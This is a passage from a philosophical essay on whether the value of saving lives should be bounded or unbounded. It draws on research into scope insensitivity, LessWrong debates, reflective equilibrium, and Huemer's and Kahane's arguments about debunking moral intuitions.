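The two stay close because, if L is the logarithm, f is (1 − e^(−0.001L))/0.001, which is roughly L − 0.0005L² when L is much smaller than 1,000. For a billion lives, L is about 20.7 and f is only about 0.2 lower. A constant smaller than 0.001 raises the ceiling and narrows the gap further. So whenever a logarithm fits a set of judgements, some bounded function fits them just as well.

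Conversely, adding one millionth of the logarithm of N to N/(N + 1,000,000) makes the function unbounded but changes its value for a billion lives by only about 0.00002.

Simplicity is a poor guide so far beyond the data. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it only until the weight is large enough to deform the spring. So although a statistician might prefer the logarithm to f because it is simpler, that is only weak evidence against a ceiling.

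Choices between gambles could provide better evidence, because they define decision utility and because people with the two functions would choose differently when the prize is large enough. Suppose a person can either save a billion lives for certain or take a gamble that saves a larger number with some probability and nobody otherwise. If the larger number is 10^100, a person with logarithmic utility takes the gamble when the probability is above 9 per cent, and a person with the utility function f takes it above 10 per cent. For 10^900 lives, the thresholds are 1 per cent and 2.3 per cent. Because f is bounded, a person with that function would refuse the gamble at any probability below about 2 per cent, however many lives it could save.

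To tell these two people apart, an experimenter would have to ask about more lives than there are atoms in the observable universe and detect a difference of one percentage point. The participants would also have to believe in the prize and have some grasp of its size.

Even with ordinary numbers, people's choices about gambles over lives don't always fit a stable curve. In one experiment by Västfjäll and colleagues, about half the participants chose a gamble in which either nobody or 150 people would die. When the better outcome was the death of one identified person, only 34 per cent chose the gamble, although the expected number of deaths had risen only from 75 to 75.5. With three identified victims, 40 per cent chose it. The rise from 34 to 40 per cent may be chance, but a smooth value function for lives can't explain why adding half an expected death reduced the share so much in the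 first place.

Judgements about extreme outcomes also depend on what the question brings to mind. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* reports a survey of 855 Americans who compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most people, and human extinction. Most ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. Of those, only 19 per cent judged extinction to be uniquely bad, meaning that going from the catastrophe to extinction was worse than going from no catastrophe to the catastrophe. The share was 67 per cent when the question described a utopian future that extinction would prevent. Neither figure measures how people value deaths alone, because those who thought about the future were considering more than the deaths.

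People can also state general rules, which cover amounts that nobody has asked them about. In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky accepts that two independent occurrences of a harm are exactly twice as bad as one. If a harm can occur any number of times, this principle rules out a limit on how bad the total can be. Someone else might think that each further occurrence matters less and that the total never exceeds some fixed amount. A sincere statement of either rule is better evidence about whether there is a limit than any list of ratings. This evidence is a judgement about a principle, and it does not depend on Weber's law.

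### Scope insensitivity as a mistake

Even if people's judgements had a ceiling, it would be a limit on what they value only if the judgements expressed their values correctly. Yudkowsky thinks that in cases of scope insensitivity they don't. He attributes the result of the appeal in which people gave more to one sick child than to a group of eight to the brain's failure to multiply. He finds it absurd to conclude instead that each child's good fortune lowers the value of the others', because then one more happy child would improve a world of over a billion happy children, while another seven would make it worse.

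He also points out that this insensitivity can lead people to save fewer lives. A person with $100 could spend $20 on each of five programs that each save 5,000 lives, or all of it on one program that saves 50,000. Someone who considers 5,000 and 50,000 lives worth the same effort has no reason to avoid the first plan, which saves half as many people.

If scope insensitivity is a mistake, we would expect people to recognise it when they think about it. *Proportion Dominance* (Bartels, 2006) tested this with a story about an anthrax attack on two cities. Participants could save 225 of the 300 people expected to die in one city, or 230 of 920 in the other. They saw both options together, so they could see that choosing the higher proportion meant saving fewer people. According to Bartels and Burnett (2011), nearly half still chose the higher proportion.

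Most participants in Bartels's studies agreed on reflection that they should not save fewer people to save a larger proportion. But *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* notes that these later judgements did not match the choices people had made. So there is better evidence that people endorse the principle than that they correct their choices to follow it. Most students in the study of three disease treatments did rank the treatments by the number of lives saved, but those treatments differed by thousands of lives, and a difference of five is easier to overlook or outweigh.

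A fundraising method called unit asking gives people another chance to correct themselves by asking how much they would give to help one member of a group before they decide what to give to the whole group. *Unit Asking* reports that this greatly increased donations to groups, because donors who had at first ignored the number of people then tried to be consistent with their answer about one person. Data Colada, a blog that examines published research, found the increase in two replications, but at about half the original size in one and a quarter in the other. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* extended the method to a series of questions and reports that its search for scope sensitivity was unsuccessful. Even where the method works, donors may raise their offers to avoid looking inconsistent rather than because they have discovered what they value.

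People in these studies agree that saving more lives is better. This is true under any increasing value function, including one with a ceiling. If 230 lives are worth more than 225, then responses that stay flat, decline or follow proportions are mistakes, but value could still level off. Yudkowsky's argument about the $100 doesn't rule out a ceiling either, because a person whose value function is bounded but always increasing would also choose to save 50,000 people over 25,000.

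To conclude that value is linear, he also needs to claim that the worth of saving one life doesn't depend on how many other lives exist. Saving three lives is then worth three times as much as saving one. This is the same kind of principle as the objection from ancient Egypt. It may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the finding that people neglect numbers.

### Scope insensitivity as a value

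Some contributors to LessWrong draw the opposite conclusion from the evidence. One argued that nobody acts as if value were linear in lives, so people's utility functions, if they have any, must be bounded. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because square root and logarithmic functions are nonlinear but unbounded.

Another contributor, in a discussion of Pascal's mugging, argued that bounded utility matches the psychological mechanisms behind our intuitions. People learn some of their intuitions from rewards. Someone who saves a thousand lives may feel a warm glow and gain some prestige, but won't get billions of times the reward of eating a chocolate bar. Habits learned from such rewards would steer people away from tiny chances of saving enormous numbers. This is a reasonable explanation of the intuition that Pascal should keep his money. But it relies on a limit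 to the rescuer's reward, and people who care about the strangers themselves may not accept that as a limit on what the rescue is worth.

*Seq Rerun Scope Insensitivity* quotes a reply to Yudkowsky in which Wei Dai compares scope insensitivity to boredom. Few people would pay a hundred times as much to see a film a hundred times as to see it once, and we call this boredom. We call it scope insensitivity when people won't pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred strangers as to save one. Dai asks why scope insensitivity is a mistake if boredom is a legitimate part of what people value.

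One answer is that people watch films for the experience, which gets worse with repetition, but the hundredth stranger has never been rescued before and would lose as much by dying as the first. This answer works for people who care what happens to the strangers. For a donor who gives only to feel good, the hundredth rescue is like the hundredth viewing of a film. Dai asks whether we value saving lives independently of the good feelings we get from it, and the answer may differ from person to person.

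Donations are also problematic as evidence that the value of a whole world is bounded. *Unbounded linear utility functions?*, a LessWrong post from 2015, defends bounded, nonlinear utility. A reader who also disliked unbounded functions replied with an example in which there are 100 billion birds and 10 million drown every year. Saving 200,000 of them changes the total number of birds by such a small fraction that any ordinary smooth function is practically a straight line over that range.

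For example, suppose the value of having B birds is B/(B + 100 billion), which never exceeds 1. Someone with this value function should still think saving 200,000 birds is 99.9999 times as good as saving 2,000. The reader added that a sudden threshold in the function wouldn't help. Someone who cared only about keeping the number of drowned birds below 9,999,000 wouldn't know exactly how many would drown, so saving 200,000 would give a much better chance of success than saving 2,000.

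A bounded function of how many birds exist therefore can't explain the almost flat offers in the bird survey, unless it bends very sharply at the current number. A function of how many birds the donor saves could explain them, because it starts from zero with every donation. But a limit on the satisfaction of having helped is compatible with any view about how good it is for birds to survive. The same objection applies to lives. In a world of eight billion people, valuing the total population by its square root, its logarithm or a function with a high ceiling makes saving a hundred people about a hundred times as good as saving one, so linear judgements about small rescues are no evidence against a bound.

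A reader of *Scope Insensitivity* suggested that people may be offering a fair share of the cost. Someone who would pay $100 to save ten swans can't afford $1 million to save 100,000. If two million swans were in danger, this reader might give $50, assuming that the same amount from one person in ten would be enough. Such an offer depends on the price of the programme and the number of other donors. It needn't rise with the number of swans, even if the donor is making no mistake and places no limit on their value.

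*Unbounded linear utility functions?* accepts that people are too insensitive to scope and that education could help, but expects that people with the right training would still have a bounded utility function, with a higher ceiling. This position is sensible, but it gives up most of the psychological evidence. If the ceiling in people's untrained judgements is too low, we can't use those judgements to find out where the correct ceiling is, or whether there is one.

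The author's remaining evidence is that few people would agree to spend all our resources to prevent a 0.001 per cent chance that someone will create and torture 10^100 people. One reader replied that such a risk would "actually freak me out", and suggested using a smaller probability.

### Hume's gap and three standards

If people's values really are bounded, and not just their judgements, an agent's values should be bounded only if the agent ought to share people's values. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be the case without explaining how. Even if people value further lives less and less, it doesn't follow that anyone should, just as it doesn't follow from a survey showing that most people neglect their savings that they should neglect them.

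The usual reply is that moral theory can only start from judgements about what matters. Yudkowsky agrees, though he rejects scope insensitivity. He says that if we deleted all our intuitions we'd be left with a rock, and he describes morality as a project of using some intuitions to correct others.

The reply is correct, but it supports a different use of the evidence. A person who finds it plausible that further lives matter less can use that judgement as a premise, because it is already a claim about value. A psychologist who reports that most people find it plausible has established a fact about people, and we still need a reason to think that their judgements are a guide to how an agent should value things. What would count as a reason depends on what makes an ideal value function correct.

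The simplest standard, on which the correct value function is the one people's choices reveal, would let psychological findings settle whether value should be bounded, but it has two problems. First, people's choices don't reveal a single function. They change with the range of rewards, the death tolls people have recently seen and the way a question presents the same facts, and some of the apparent curvature in choices about money may come from noisy perception of the payoffs. Second, the standard makes it impossible for people to choose badly by their own judgment, because whatever they usually do counts as correct. Yet nearly half of Bartels's participants chose to save fewer people, and most participants thought on reflection that this was wrong. Baron (2001), in *Normative and prescriptive implications of individual differences*, rejects the standard outright, arguing that a model of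 how people should choose must be justified by analysis rather than consensus.

A more promising standard is what people would value after reflection. The philosopher John Rawls described a method called reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until they agree. Psychology can identify the judgements people start with and discover which ones they give up when they learn more or notice a conflict. The relevant evidence for a bound on value would be that people still accept it after this process, regardless of how strongly they felt it at first.

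Consistency alone doesn't determine how much to value helping strangers. Suppose someone would give $10 to help one stranger and $1,000 to help a million strangers in the same way. They could multiply $10 by a million and conclude that helping the million is worth $10 million. They could divide $1,000 by a million and conclude that helping one stranger is worth a tenth of a cent. Or they could keep both answers and accept that each further stranger matters less. In *Questioning the Foundations of EA*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer favours raising our concern for strangers to the level of our concern for people we know. Another doubts that our emotions could ever fully do this, because fathers care more about their own children, even before seeing them, than about strangers' children.

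Thoughtful people also reach different conclusions. After reflection, Yudkowsky chose to add up harms. A commenter on *Is Morality a Valid Preference?* thought about torture and dust specks on and off for half a year and decided to reject every moral system in which the torture is preferable, adding that if this made their morality insensitive to scope, "then so be it". One of them might change their mind with more time. If not, this standard may imply that some agents should have bounded values and others shouldn't.

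Anyone reflecting on whether value should be bounded would also have to deal with arguments such as McGee's and Savage's, and with the strange choices that bounded agents make when their utility is near its upper limit. Another LessWrong contributor agreed that people's utility functions are probably bounded, but didn't want an agent that acts for others to have a bounded one, because it might discount the welfare of the contributor's friends if a billion other people were already doing well.

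On the third standard, what is good doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) defends a view of this kind, on which moral facts exist independently of our intuitions, much as physical facts exist independently of our observations, and we learn about them through intuition. People's values could then be bounded while value itself is unbounded, or the other way round.

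Huemer accepts the gap between "is" and "ought", but thinks psychology can still matter to ethics. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think an intuition is false, and he argues that such a reason must come from other ethical intuitions. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think an intuition is unreliable, and it can come from plain facts. Evidence that people misjudge large numbers could undercut the intuition that a billion deaths are hardly worse than a million, but it couldn't show how much worse they are.

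Widespread agreement that value levels off may not be strong evidence either. Huemer describes a detective who interviews six witnesses separately about a getaway car. Two give the same licence number, and the other four each give a different one. The detective should believe the two who agree, even though most of the witnesses are wrong, because two people are very unlikely to invent the same number. This reasoning works only if the witnesses didn't influence each other. If thousands of people feel that value levels off because they share the same compressed sense of number, their judgments aren't independent either, so their agreement adds little support.

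### Explaining intuitions by their causes

Critics of bounded value often argue that people find it intuitive only because of how their brains handle quantity. Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) sets out the general form of such arguments. They have a causal premise, that a certain process explains why someone holds a belief, and an epistemic premise, that the process doesn't track the truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. In this case, the causal premise is that people feel additional lives matter less because of a number sense that evolved for purposes such as comparing amounts of food, and the epistemic premise is that this number sense doesn't track how much lives matter.

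Kahane points out that these arguments assume there is a truth about value, independent of our attitudes, for the process to track. Someone who thinks values are whatever people endorse after reflection can learn where an intuition came from and go on endorsing it. The arguments also can't justify the opposite belief, that value keeps growing without limit.

This argument also applies to the intuition that value is linear. The Mundurucu's answers on the number line suggest that people don't acquire exact counting just by growing up. A person who has spent years at school adding up coins, marks and measurements may come to feel that the value of lives must add up too. They might feel this even if it didn't, because their teachers weren't trying to teach them how to value lives.

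Huemer would probably resist this comparison. He thinks evolution is less likely to have distorted our intuitions about whether values add up than our attitudes to incest or to our own children, because our ancestors did little abstract reasoning. He also thinks culture mostly influences more specific rules, such as whom one may marry. But arithmetic is a very abstract part of culture, and nearly everyone who reads moral philosophy learned it at school.

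Huemer himself points out that abstract intuitions are also weak because people accept a generalisation after considering only typical cases. The typical cases for adding up lives involve two people, or ten, or a few thousand. A function with a high ceiling is also practically a straight line over that range, so we can't learn from these cases whether the rule still holds for 10^100 lives.

Some of Huemer's most trusted principles are compatible with both bounded and unbounded value. One is that adding something valuable to a situation, without making anything in it worse, always makes the situation better. This rules out a value function that stops rising at ten billion lives, but not one that keeps rising toward a limit without reaching it.

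The two intuitions still differ in one respect. Counting is learned, but it gives the right answer about how many people there are, whereas the approximate sense of number often doesn't. If someone thinks that saving 200,000 people is hardly better than saving 2,000 because the two numbers feel alike, counting can expose the factual error behind the judgement. But it can't show that someone is mistaken who knows exactly how large both numbers are and still thinks that further lives matter less, because arithmetic can't settle whether value is proportional to number.

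Kahane raises a similar doubt about Peter Singer's defence of utilitarianism. Singer argues that evolution can explain why people favour their relatives and friends, but not why some care about everyone equally. In *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism* (2005), he also argues that we shouldn't test moral theories by reflective equilibrium, because many moral intuitions come from mental shortcuts.

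Kahane replies with the example of a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. It would be odd to tell him that, since there is nothing special about his backyard, he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting it on every lawn is pointless too. If evolution's influence discredits people's concern for those close to them, it also casts doubt on the impartial concern that people reach by extending it, even when that concern is multiplied by the number of people alive.

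*Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* calls such selective debunking "unstable in both directions". An explanation strong enough to discredit an opponent's intuitions can probably discredit one's own, and a defence of one's own will probably protect the opponent's too. If someone dismisses the feeling that goodness levels off by pointing to that feeling's origin, they therefore need a reason to trust the feeling that lives add up, other than that it came from arithmetic lessons.
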